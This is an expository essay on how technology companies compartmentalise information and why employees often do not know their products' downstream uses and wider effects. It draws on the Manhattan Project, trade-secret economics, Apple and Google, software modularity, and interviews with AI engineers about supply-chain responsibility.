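# Information compartmentalisation in technology companies and what employees know about their products' wider effects

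## What compartmentalisation is and what it hides from employees

Compartmentalisation means dividing information inside an organisation so that each person sees only the part their task requires. Armies and intelligence services have the most formal versions, but ordinary employers do it too. In a technology company, the people who build a product may therefore understand their own part well but know little about who uses the product or how it affects people who never bought it.

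In *Secrecy at Work*, the organisation scholars Costas and Grey argue that secrecy exists in every workplace, and they do not treat it as wrong in itself. A hospital should keep patient records secret, for example, but it should not conceal malpractice. Whether compartmentalisation is wrong likewise depends largely on what information a company restricts and from whom.

### How information fails to reach people

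Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells mapping software. She maintains a service that estimates a phone's location from nearby radio signals. Other firms pay to build the service into their apps, but she has never seen a list of those firms.

The most ordinary reason an engineer may not know who buys her product is that she works in a silo, meaning a team that exchanges little information with other teams, whether or not anyone intended this. The customer list sits in a sales database that nobody thought to connect to the tools engineers use. If she asked for the list, she might have it within the hour.

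A company may also apply a need-to-know rule, which gives access only to people whose task requires it. For example, a contract with a defence agency might limit the customer's name to a dozen people, and an engineer outside that group who asked for it would be refused. For firms with classified contracts, US federal regulations (eCFR) define need-to-know as a determination, by someone who already holds the information, that another person requires it for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". An engineer who wants to know whether her work harms anyone therefore has no need to know in this sense, however good her reasons, unless finding out is part of her job.

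The last possibility is selective information flow, where some findings circulate inside a company while others are held back, reworded or never produced. A researcher at the mapping company discovers that some people use apps built on the service to follow former partners. Two managers and a lawyer read the report. The presentation to all staff mentions only "user trust", and the follow-up study never gets a budget. The engineer can open every document her colleagues can and still not learn of the problem. This form is harder for employees to detect than a need-to-know rule because nobody refuses them access.

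Costas and Grey, following the philosopher Sissela Bok, count concealment as secrecy only if it is intentional, so accidentally forgetting to mention something does not qualify. By that test, need-to-know rules and most selective flow are secrecy, but an unplanned silo is not. They add, however, that intention does not require a worked-out plan. A manager who notices a silo and leaves it alone because it is convenient falls somewhere in between.

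They also distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on official rules or laws (their example is Google's search algorithm), from informal secrecy, which rests on social norms. American intelligence agencies use a narrower term, "compartmentation", which covers only the formal kind. The glossary in the CIA's *Draft DCID No. 1/XX, Compartmentation* describes it as "formal systems of restricted access to intelligence activities". That definition suits a spy agency, but applied to a company it would miss silos and much of the selective flow of information.

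### What there is to know

The engineer could be ignorant of quite different things. She almost certainly knows what her component does, including how accurately it estimates position in a city and how much battery it drains. She can do good work with that knowledge alone because the software is modular, which means people can use one part without knowing how the others work.

Downstream use is what customers and others later do with a component or product. One customer might use it to run a weather app, another to time delivery drivers, and a third to collect location histories and sell them. Much of this is in the company's records, so in principle someone could tell an employee about it, though the company itself may lose track once a customer resells the data.

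Wider effects are the consequences for people other than the company and its paying customers. For the location service, these might include the effects of constant timing on drivers' working days and of selling location data on people's privacy. Measuring the total would require studying all the apps together, using data that the mapping company mostly does not hold, and quite possibly nobody has done this. An employee's ignorance of wider effects is therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding them, although a company can also choose not to commission the study that would reveal them.

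People who discuss technology workers often run together three claims: that employees do not know how people use their products or what the products do to society, that companies keep them from knowing, and that they would act differently if they knew. The engineer in the example may be ignorant because of a silo, in which case the first claim is true of her and the second is not. She may also learn about the firm that sells location histories and carry on, because she needs the salary or thinks the service does more good than harm. The third claim would then be false of her. Testing the first claim requires evidence of what employees know, testing the second requires evidence of what managers decided to withhold, and testing the third requires evidence of what employees did after they found out.

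### The Manhattan Project

The clearest historical case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. At its peak it employed 130,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, and most of them did not know what they were helping to make.

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes two explicit rules. First, people could have classified information only if they needed it to do their job, and only as much as the job required. Second, managers were to organise staff into small teams, each working on its own phase and forbidden to inspect or discuss the work of others. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each man to "know everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

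The Army applied compartmentalisation well beyond the laboratories. It divided plant blueprints so that no single reader could infer much about the whole, and told commercial suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for.

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Y-12 plant used large magnetic machines called calutrons to separate the explosive form of uranium from the common one. Only people with advanced degrees in physics or engineering had run the machines at the University of California laboratory in Berkeley that developed them. The contractor at Oak Ridge could not find enough people with those qualifications, so it hired young women out of high school and trained them to watch meters and turn knobs. Sixty years later, Gladys Owens remembered a man in authority telling her training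 class, "I can only tell you how to do it". The Y-12 plant history *Both construction and operations continue to increase* includes her recollection and also describes how engineers adjusted the meters as the uranium became purer, so that operators always aimed for the same reading and got no clue about the product from it.

About 10,000 women did this work, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, and they learned its purpose on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima with uranium from their machines. This is the best available figure for how many people found out only from the announcement, but it covers one group of workers at one plant. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that most workers across the project generally did not know exactly what their own facility made, but it gives no number.

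The two accounts differ on what the operators heard in the meantime. The National Park Service writes that administrators gave them no clue. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials gave employees at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. If so, officials misled some operators as well as withholding information from them, which goes further than need-to-know requires.

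Badge colours marked levels of clearance, and the senior scientists with white badges generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Security and Secrecy*, 2014). At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings. Borpujari, in *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that the project developed in-groups, out-groups and groups in between, and that managers kept changing what they disclosed as the work grew. Gustafsson writes in *How covert innovation can work in practice* that people outside the inner circle learned that there was a secret and why it mattered, and got enough technical context to do their jobs.

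Sometimes staff were not told enough to work safely. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had assumed that the plant would never hold a dangerous quantity, not realising that water slows neutrons and so greatly reduces the quantity needed. When Feynman went to fix the problem, a colonel at first wanted him to give the staff safety rules and no physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and the colonel gave way. Feynman told stories for effect, but the difficulty is real, because a need-to-know rule works only if whoever applies it knows what information the task requires.

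The secrecy also kept information from workers more effectively than from foreign spies. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations, and *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), notes that the Soviet Union learned nearly everything about the bomb anyway.

### What the workers did once they knew

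Mary Lowe Michel was seventeen when she started at Oak Ridge in late 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile of her, she transferred to K-25, another uranium plant, when it needed typists. By her own account she had been a teletype operator, and she went on to draw uranium samples from furnaces and analyse them in a laboratory. In the museum's *Mary Lowe Michel’s Interview*, recorded in 2005, she explained that she had understood her laboratory task without knowing what it was for. When the news of the bombing came, people celebrated in the streets for hours. Michel, troubled by her own small part in it, went to her room and wept. She knew of nobody else who had reacted that way.

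Her feelings about the bomb later softened when she learned about the planned invasion of Japan and the deaths it would have caused. She also valued the friends she made and the experience she gained at Oak Ridge. She was still clear that she would not knowingly work on such a weapon again.

This is weak support for the claim that knowledge changes what people do. Michel was answering a hypothetical question sixty years after the event, and by her own account she was the exception. The crowds could have been dancing out of relief at the prospect of peace as easily as out of approval of the bomb, so they do not prove that her colleagues would have stayed had they known. According to the National Park Service, Ruth Huddleston, a calutron operator, told an interviewer that she disliked having had a part in the deaths but also that somebody had to do it.

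Feynman's account of a computing group at Los Alamos is evidence to the contrary. The Army had recruited bright young men with engineering ability, put them to work on calculating machines and told them nothing. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain what the numbers meant, and the group then finished nine problems in three months. They invented better methods and worked nights without supervision. Feynman credits the explanation, but some of the improvement surely had other causes, because the previous supervisor had neglected the group and the men also began running several problems at once. Even so, telling them that they were building a bomb made them work harder.

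The project's scientists complained mainly about wasted time. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the realisation that enough explosive uranium for bombs could be produced, and that the country could otherwise have had that uranium eighteen months earlier. But Groves thought the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work, and at Y-12 he may have been right. The National Park Service reports that the young operators ran the machines more efficiently than the scientists did, partly because they called a supervisor when something went wrong instead of trying to fix it themselves.

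### Why a company is different

The Manhattan Project shows how far compartmentalisation can go, but a company lacks most of what made it possible. The government fenced the sites, had the FBI check every worker's background and censored the mail at Los Alamos. Security officers monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and a voluntary press code asked editors not to mention uranium. Calutron operators recalled colleagues who asked too many questions and then disappeared from their jobs. A company can use contracts, restrict access and dismiss staff. Apple can hide an unreleased product from most of its own engineers, and Google could develop Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, without telling most of its staff. Neither can stop employees from reading news about a product once it is released, and employees often use the product themselves. Companies therefore find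 it harder to keep employees ignorant about a public product, and more of that ignorance may come from employees not looking.

What is kept secret differs too. The bomb had a single purpose, and knowing it was enough to make sense of everyone's work. Groves knew the entire project. A general product such as the location service has many uses, acquires new ones after release and may have effects that no executive could list. Its employees also have no equivalent of 6 August 1945, when everyone found out at once. Evidence of wider effects tends to emerge slowly and be disputed, so an employee can miss it even if nobody hid it.

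Oak Ridge workers at least knew there was a secret, because they had signed a pledge to keep quiet and saw billboards about secrecy. Someone in a software company with friendly colleagues and an open document system may have no idea that they are missing any information.

Finally, companies have different reasons for secrecy than the Manhattan Project did. Its leaders were hiding a weapon from Germany and Japan in wartime, and even the scientists who hated the restrictions tended to concede afterwards that some had been necessary. Companies have more ordinary concerns, such as competitors, leaks, customers' privacy and lawsuits, and some of these justify much less secrecy than others.

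## Why companies restrict information inside the firm

Much of what a company knows is in its employees' heads, and they can take that knowledge with them when they leave. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a case study of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research unit, cites research showing that about nine in ten entrepreneurs in high-tech and professional services had previously worked for an established firm in the same sector. It also cites a study of the founders of 500 fast-growing private companies in 1989, which found that the vast majority had adapted an idea from an earlier job.

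Patents protect only some of this knowledge. According to *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret* in MIT Sloan Management Review, a company that applies for a patent has to publish details of the invention, and the protection ends after 20 years. A trade secret can last forever, but US law protects it only if the company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A customer list can qualify as a trade secret, so the mapping company in the earlier example has a legal reason to keep its list from engineers who do not need it, even if it trusts them.

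Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, sorts the ways a firm can protect its knowledge into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. Rules include confidentiality clauses and limits on which documents an employee may open. Compensation schemes make leaving expensive, for example through stock options that an employee forfeits by resigning early. Structural isolation separates employees so that few of them can piece together the full secret. Liebeskind concludes that these measures are difficult and costly, so a firm has to decide which secrets are worth protecting.

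A generous pension protects a secret while leaving the employees who know it fully informed, whereas isolation and rules that limit access protect it by keeping employees ignorant.

### When sharing pays

Rønde's *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001) models a firm whose employees may take its secrets to a competitor because the law protects those secrets weakly. If the firm shares its secrets with fewer employees, it works less efficiently, but competitors have fewer people worth hiring away. Restricting information is most profitable when it reduces efficiency only slightly and competition is moderate. A plausible reason for the effect of competition is that a leak does little damage when competition is weak, while a firm facing tough competition would pay so much to keep employees who know its secrets that it has less need to restrict information.

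Rønde also shows that a firm restricting information does better to give its employees different information than to give some of them more than others. If two engineers each know half of a design, a competitor can't get all of it by hiring only one of them, as it could if one engineer knew the whole design. A firm that followed this advice would have many employees who understand part of the product and few who understand all of it, even if it never wanted to hide anything from them.

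The HP Labs study proposes that a firm will share more information when employees need it to make good decisions and a leak would do little harm, when the firm trusts its employees, and when it can rely on patents, non-disclosure agreements or non-compete clauses.

In the model in the study's mathematical appendix, the first leak does all the damage. If each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among k people is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, telling 100 people creates a 63% chance of a leak, and telling another 100 raises it only to 87%. Excluding a few people from a secret that hundreds already know therefore achieves little, and in the model a firm does best either to share information about a task with everyone or to restrict it for everyone. Under restriction, colleagues get a filtered version, perhaps from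 a manager who passes on part of what an engineer reported. Modularity reduces the damage from filtering because each team's work depends less on what other teams know.

Suppose that telling one more employee how customers use a product raises the company's profit by b, because she makes better decisions. She leaks the information with probability p, and a leak costs the company L. The company gains by telling her if b is greater than pL.

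Suppose that telling an employee something is worth $2,000 to the company, and that a leak would cost it $50 million. If the company thinks there is a 0.01% chance that she will leak the information, the expected loss is $5,000, so it doesn't tell her. If it thinks the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is $500, so it does. The same information can therefore be shared or withheld depending on how much the company trusts her.

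### What the company leaves out

Now suppose that informing an employee is worth $4,000 on average to people outside the company, because she sometimes notices that the product is hurting people and gets it fixed. With p at 0.01%, telling her brings a total benefit of $6,000 against an expected loss of $5,000, so sharing is worthwhile overall. But the company receives only $2,000 of the benefit and bears the whole expected loss, so it still restricts the information. Economists call a benefit like the $4,000 an externality, because it goes to people who have no part in the decision.

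Only part of the $50 million may be a loss to society. If a competitor copies a design it did not pay to develop, for example, companies may invest less in the next one. But some of the $50 million may come from the exposure of real harm. If customers leave because they have learned that a product is bad for them, the company loses money, but society does not, because the customers are better off for knowing. If $40 million were of this kind, the expected loss to society from telling the employee would be only $1,000, and sharing would be worthwhile even without the $4,000. The company, however, has reason to count the full $50 million, and more if it fears that what employees write about harm will become evidence in court.

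The figures are illustrative. Outsiders gain the $4,000 only if the employee recognises the harm, reports it and persuades somebody to act. The company may also benefit, since fixing a problem early can avoid a lawsuit or a recall, and its interests would then be closer to everyone else's.

A company that considers only its own losses can also restrict access too little. A leak of customers' medical records, for example, hurts the customers more than the company.

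### What HP Labs guarded

*Knowledge protection in firms* draws on interviews with five people at a single HP Labs site: the lab director, a senior research manager, two research engineers and a liaison officer who had moved to another business unit. The sample is very small and the interviewees were experts in information security, but few companies let outsiders ask about this subject.

The lab director said the lab had deliberately chosen to keep as much information as possible open among employees, because the exchange of ideas was worth the risk. The researchers found that staff cared much more about protecting clients, who included government agencies and financial institutions, than about protecting technical information, which the researchers had expected the lab to guard most closely. A leak could bring contractual penalties and sometimes criminal liability, but the greater fear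 was losing future business from that client and from others who heard about it. The lab kept government material off its internal network, on disconnected machines, and aimed to destroy it as quickly as possible.

Clients may want to keep their use of a product confidential, which limits what the supplier's employees know about downstream use. The liaison officer said that clients had asked him not to pass their information back to HP, and that an HP research project had asked him not to pass its research to the client. When a customer asks for such secrecy, the supplier's engineers don't learn how the product is used, and the supplier could not easily change that by being more open itself.

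Staff complained mainly that security caused delays, though the researchers had expected to hear that it led to worse decisions or less creativity. On one software project, the lab put identifying tags into each copy of the source code so that it could trace a leak. The tags worked but made the project take longer. Work with researchers in a developing country was slow partly because that country required encrypted messages, while HP's auditing rules favoured plain text. A company that protects its ideas this way may lose some of its head start over competitors, which is often as valuable as the ideas themselves.

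One of the engineers admitted to an informal exception. If a colleague at HP was about to make a serious mistake because they didn't know a restricted fact, the engineer would reveal it and ask them not to spread it. But the engineer could never reveal some information to people outside the company, "no matter how badly that will impact on that person". The engineer was talking about business partners, but the same rule would apply to a member of the public.

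### Apple and Google

Apple is the best-known example of a technology company that restricts information internally. The journalist Adam Lashinsky writes that its employees know something big is happening when carpenters put up new walls in their building. MacRumors' *How Apple's Organizational Structure and Policies Contribute to Company's Strict Secrecy* (2012), which summarises an extract from Lashinsky's book *Inside Apple*, reports that the company tells staff only what they need to know, using a patchwork of clearances. TechRadar's *Apple's rampant culture of secrecy detailed* reports that new staff often did not know their real job until their first day. *Knowledge protection in firms* quotes a 2008 New York Times report that Apple divided big projects among small teams and told employees not to fraternise with other groups, which is close to what Rønde's model recommends.

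Lashinsky relied on scores of former employees, and his account is now more than a decade old. It also concerns secrecy about products before their release. Knowledge at Wharton's introduction to an interview with him describes Apple's employees waiting as anxiously as anyone to learn what a new iPad would be. That secrecy ends with the launch, so it cannot explain why an employee still does not know, years later, how the product affects people, although the habits and barriers that protected the launch may outlast it.

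Apple has also relaxed its rules when secrecy became too damaging. In late 2016 its new head of AI, Russ Salakhutdinov, told a machine-learning conference that Apple's researchers could publish. *Knowledge protection in firms* suggests that competition in AI had made delay more harmful. Apple may equally have found that good academics would not join a company that forbade them to publish.

Google began by sharing information widely among its employees. Business Insider's *How Google's culture of transparency helps it prevent 'backstabbing'* reports that software engineers got access to almost all of the company's code on their first day. Every employee could read everyone else's goals and question the founders at a weekly meeting. Fortune (2019) traces the idea to open-source software, whose developers publish their code so that anyone can improve it, and notes that Google was still advertising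 its openness to recruits in 2015. Two former executives, Eric Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg, wrote that the default was "to share virtually everything", including information about upcoming products. They also wrote that Google tracked down and fired employees who leaked.

In terms of the example above, Google bet that trust and the threat of dismissal would keep p low, and that b was large because engineers who could see one another's code would improve it. It made an exception for sensitive data such as users' personal information, which most engineers do not need and which would be very damaging if leaked.

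People who argue against this openness cite the case of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project. In February 2017 Waymo, the company Google had created from that project, sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 documents weeks before leaving to start a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought six months later for an estimated $680 million. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets.

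The case shows how large L can be, but it is weaker evidence for compartmentalisation than it looks, because Levandowski was a senior member of the project and a need-to-know rule would probably have let him see much of what he took. Such rules work better against people on the edge of a project than against those at its centre, who know the most.

Fortune reports that Google's openness also proved valuable to activists inside the company, since employees who can read about a project can object to it. A manager might see this as a drawback of sharing information, while people affected by the project might see it as a benefit. Google later restricted access to more of its internal information.

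### What secrecy does to employees

So far p has been a fixed number, but restrictions may change it. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, surveyed and interviewed 111 employees at two American high-tech companies, one with about 125 staff and the other with more than 70,000. Some of the companies' rules restricted access to trade secrets, and others governed how employees handled the secrets they already had. Employees who were more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect trade secrets, while those more familiar with the handling rules felt more obliged.

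Hannah suggests in MIT Sloan Management Review that access restrictions imply that the company does not trust its staff, while handling rules imply that it does. The study measured associations, so other explanations are possible. For example, people whose requests for access had often failed may already have been unhappy. But if Hannah is right, restricting information to reduce leaks is partly self-defeating, because the people who still know something feel less obliged to keep it secret.

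Employees also tend to evade rules that slow them down. At one of the companies, salespeople had to check with the legal department before telling customers about upcoming products. One salesman said it was easier to ask for forgiveness than permission, so he told customers what he needed to and pleaded ignorance later.

Keeping secrets for an employer has both drawbacks and benefits for employees. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports five main studies and two supplementary ones, with 12,211 participants. In one, 592 full-time employees in the United States and Britain rated 3,046 workplace secrets. Secrets they were still keeping made them feel more isolated than secrets that had since come out, but also higher in status. The differences were small, 0.14 points for isolation and 0.19 for status, whereas answers typically varied by more than a point.

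In an experiment, 771 people each read a job advertisement that either required secrecy or did not mention it. Those who read the secretive version expected the job to be more isolating (by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale) and more meaningful (by 0.25 points), but no more stressful. When Slepian and colleagues asked 460 employees to recall a secret, those who had to keep one from some of their own colleagues, as compartmentalisation requires, reported more isolation (2.78 on average) than those who had to keep one only from outsiders (2.34).

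The largest sample came from a 2016 survey of US federal employees, about 8,400 of whom answered the relevant questions. Those whose jobs required secrecy reported slightly more stress (0.06 points on a five-point scale) and slightly more meaningful work (0.13 points). Their overall job satisfaction was about the same as everyone else's. The survey cannot show that secrecy caused these differences. The difference in meaningful work shrank by about half after Slepian and colleagues adjusted for factors such as seniority.

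Halevy suggests in Harrison's *Office Confidential* (2024) that secrets make people feel valued but not powerful, because they can do little with what they know. An employee told in confidence that a product is harmful may be in that position. Feeling trusted might make it easier to stay quiet, although none of these studies tested that.

Employees who are kept out of secrets react differently. Slepian and two other colleagues ran two experiments and then studied 364 employees and their 77 supervisors at a marketing consultancy. Columbia Business School reports that employees who thought their leaders were keeping secrets from them could see it as a breach of trust, and became less willing to do more than their job required. They may also be less likely to speak up about problems at work, and people who found it hard to trust others reacted most strongly. Such reactions could reduce the $4,000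 in the example, because an employee who resents being excluded may notice harm and not report it.

Slepian advises leaders to be clear about what they cannot share and why, which can help only employees who know there is a secret.

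## Divided teams and training for a single function

The firm in Rønde's model and the managers at Apple restrict information on purpose. But an engineer can also know very little about her product's effects at a company that is willing to tell her everything. Software engineers divide large systems into parts so that nobody has to understand a whole system, and employers then hire, train and reward people for work on their own part.

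### Hiding details from colleagues

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two in two different ways. The program reads lines of text, such as book titles, and for each word in a line, it makes a version of the line that starts with that word. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any word in it.

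The obvious division follows the order of the work, with one module to read the lines, another to make the versions, another to sort them and another to print. Parnas objected that all these modules depend on how the program stores the lines in memory. If one programmer changes the storage format to save space, the others have to rewrite their modules too. He preferred to put storage in a module of its own. The other modules get each word or character through it and never access the stored text directly, so the storage module's programmer can change the format without telling anybody.

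Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module should contain one decision that is likely to change, and other modules should have access only to its interface, a fixed list of requests they can make.

This kind of hiding is a convenience. The other programmers could read the storage module, but they don't need to, and in a big system few ever will. Parnas wanted to hide only how a part works, and his principle gives no reason to hide what the whole system is for. He cared about that himself, and in 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile defence system because he did not believe anyone could make its software trustworthy.

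However, an interface hides information in both directions. When an app requests a phone's location from the mapping company's service, the app's developer doesn't learn how the service works it out, which is what Parnas intended. The engineer who maintains the service also doesn't learn why the app wants the location, because the request doesn't include a reason and is the same whether it comes from a weather app or a firm that sells location histories.

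Four years before Parnas, the programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organisation can only design systems that copy its own lines of communication. Two modules work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, which requires them to communicate. In his best-known example, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

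That is an anecdote, but MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak later found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of programs that did the same job. In each pair, the program written by scattered volunteers was more modular than the one written by a team working together at a company.

If Conway was right, a manager who draws an organisation chart also determines much of what people can find out from the software. At the mapping company, where engineers and sales staff rarely talk, nobody is likely to build a tool that shows engineers which customers send which requests, even if nobody has decided against it.

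### Why large systems need modules

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s, tried the opposite approach. He recalls in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that he wanted every programmer to have all the project's documentation. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and updating it took a significant part of everyone's day. Even so, Brooks thought that Parnas's idea of shielding programmers from one another's work would lead to disaster, because it relied on people defining every interface perfectly. In the anniversary edition twenty years later, he conceded that Parnas had been right.

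Brooks also pointed out how quickly the need for communication grows with the number of people. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand engineers make 499,500 pairs. If the company splits them into 100 teams of ten and everyone talks to everyone in their own team, there are 45 pairs per team, or 4,500 in all. A single link between every two teams adds 4,950, for a total of 9,450, about a fiftieth of the original number. Keeping all thousand engineers fully informed would leave them little time to write software.

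The evidence on quality is less clear. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) lists older studies in which modular software needed fewer repairs and was easier to fix, but also others in which too many small modules caused errors where they connected. In practice, programmers have mostly settled on modularity. Large open-source projects aim for it too, although nobody there can order anyone to write code in a particular way.

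Engineers can still learn what their product does to people. A few pages on who uses a system and what has gone wrong would take far less time to read than Brooks's documentation. But in a company divided into modules, writing those pages may not be anyone's job.

### One model from the laboratory to the power station

Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. Such a system may begin as published academic research, which the maintainers of an open-source library then turn into a trained model that anyone can download. A systems integrator, a firm that combines products from several suppliers for one client, trains the model further to suit the plant's cameras. The plant's own staff may adapt it again.

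The researchers can see how accurately their method finds people in a standard set of test images, read reviewers' comments and notice who cites them. Unless somebody writes to them, they have no particular reason to hear about the power plant.

The library's maintainers see bug reports, download counts and how fast the model runs on different chips. An open-source licence usually lets people use the software without identifying themselves, so the maintainers can't tell whether a download came from a student, a power plant's supplier or a factory that wants to time its workers' breaks.

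The integrator knows the most about this particular use. Its engineers visit the site, see where the cameras point and watch the system raise false alarms in testing, but they may never see it again after they hand it over. One person Widder and Nafus interviewed had worked closely with a customer to build an AI system on the customer's premises, but could not tell what the customer did with it after the prototype phase.

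The plant's guards see every alarm and the person who set it off. If the system keeps missing people in wheelchairs, the guards are the most likely to notice, but they don't know which images the model was trained on, so they can't tell whether the camera or the training data is to blame. The researchers might be able to tell them, if the guards knew whom to ask. The cameras also record people who work at none of these places, such as someone who walks a dog past the fence every morning.

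Knowledge of a model's weaknesses tends to stay with the people who built it, while knowledge of its effects collects among the people who use it. Similarly, the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought of their work as near to or far from the end user, and believed that control over a system's effects grew as its possible uses narrowed.

### Responsibility further along the chain

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

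A researcher who had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models was pleased that its applications were potentially endless. Asked whether any use of it would concern him, he could think only of the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, since he had not made the gun.

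People in the middle of the chain placed responsibility on those both before and after them. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation took no responsibility for the underlying open-source framework because he had not written it. He also did not think it was up to him to check the translations for bias. He said that his audience cared about performance figures and that any engineer who used his work would know what bias was. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

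A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for defence clients welcomed his distance from customers. His programme managers acted as a "buffer" between the engineers and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Colleagues sometimes still pulled him into conversations with customers, and the company was improving its process to prevent this. He knew that his clients were in the defence industry, but the buffer spared him the details. He still expected the company to vet its customers, and he thought about how someone might misuse its software to encourage suicide.

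Some participants wanted to know more. One could not say for certain whether the US Army used the software framework he worked on. He recalled engineers at Google, or some other company, who had not known where their work ended up, and said he would like to be told "when my software is used. Where? For what purpose?" When another participant told friends and family that he worked in AI, they asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, and he could not honestly dismiss the question.

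The only woman among the 27 worked on a team that built computer-vision systems, usually to automate quality control. A client asked for what it called "object tracking". She inspected the client's footage and found that it showed garment workers, whose day ran from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would follow their movements to determine what they were doing and report anyone taking a break as doing nothing. She said nobody on her team really wanted the project. They gave it low priority until the client lost interest.

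Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who looked at the data. If so, her colleagues depended on her to tell them what the project was, because they would have learned very little from the client's label for it. Nobody had hidden anything from them, and they could have watched the footage themselves, but watching it was her job.

Her story is also the study's clearest case of someone seeing a downstream use and acting on it. But it is one team's experience, and the client may have withdrawn for its own reasons.

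Widder and Nafus also found limits to the separation. Companies that wanted to please customers had to learn how people used their products. One participant preferred to distribute a framework to people who signed up with an email address, so that the company would know who they were. Another said his company had cancelled a contract after the press exposed a customer's unethical use of its software. Bad publicity can therefore inform companies about how their products are used, but only after something has gone wrong.

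The study cannot show how common any of these attitudes are, because Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts and other participants, and they seldom count how many people held a view. People who agree to an interview about ethics may also think about harm more than their colleagues do. Widder and Nafus recorded what engineers believed about responsibility but did not check what each could have found out by asking. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they do not cover engineers who build products on the chatbots and agents that companies have sold since.

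Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) lists modularity and the idea of a supply chain as one of four common barriers to responsible work on AI. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture. It reviews existing research rather than presenting new measurements, but it suggests that other researchers take the problem seriously. Because lack of power is a separate barrier, an engineer who can see the whole chain may still be unable to change anything.

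### Training for the technical part

Engineers may arrive at a company already used to leaving social questions to others. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges from their first year until after graduation. She asked how much importance they gave to professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness, which includes improving society and helping others. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their education.

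Cech blames a culture in which students learn to treat social and political questions as separate from engineering, value technical skills above social ones, and assume that society already rewards people fairly. Students' views were related to what their own programmes emphasised, so she thinks colleges could do better.

Cech's findings fit what Widder and Nafus heard, but they have limits. The students came from four colleges, which do not represent a whole country, and started in the early 2000s. Ideals may also fade between the ages of eighteen and twenty-three whatever people study. Cech measured what the students cared about rather than what they knew, and the two are connected only indirectly. For example, an engineer who thinks customers are not an engineering matter is less likely to ask the sales team for a list of them.

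Universities have since introduced ethics courses for computer scientists. Such a course might help an engineer recognise a problem, but it cannot show her who uses her software. The translation engineer already knew about bias and still left it for the next person to fix, so it is unclear what a lecture on bias would have changed.

Some of the narrowing happens in ordinary research practice. One university researcher told Widder and Nafus that conference audiences don't usually ask what ethical steps he took and just want to see his results. A student building software to detect cancer in X-rays admitted that he did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge how differences in the amount of light had affected his data. This is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because a model that has learned the quirks of one machine may fail on another.

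It is much harder to establish what companies teach new staff. Someone who joins a team to speed up a database will learn about the database first and may never learn about the customers. One interview participant said he had no time in his normal week for responsible AI and that nobody senior had told him to worry about it, but this is one person's account and is not specifically about onboarding.

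Cech surveyed her students again about eighteen months after they graduated, but by then they had been through both college and a first job, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two. A proper test would follow new employees from before their first day, at some companies that introduce engineers to customers and at others that don't. Without such a test, the claim that onboarding narrows people's view is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

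### What a team's targets leave out

Managers also direct employees' attention by rewarding certain numbers. In *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), a person who works on ethics at a technology company says that employees have incentives to bring in revenue, launch things and increase user engagement, such as clicks or time on a site. Harm caused by a product lowers these figures only if it also drives people away.

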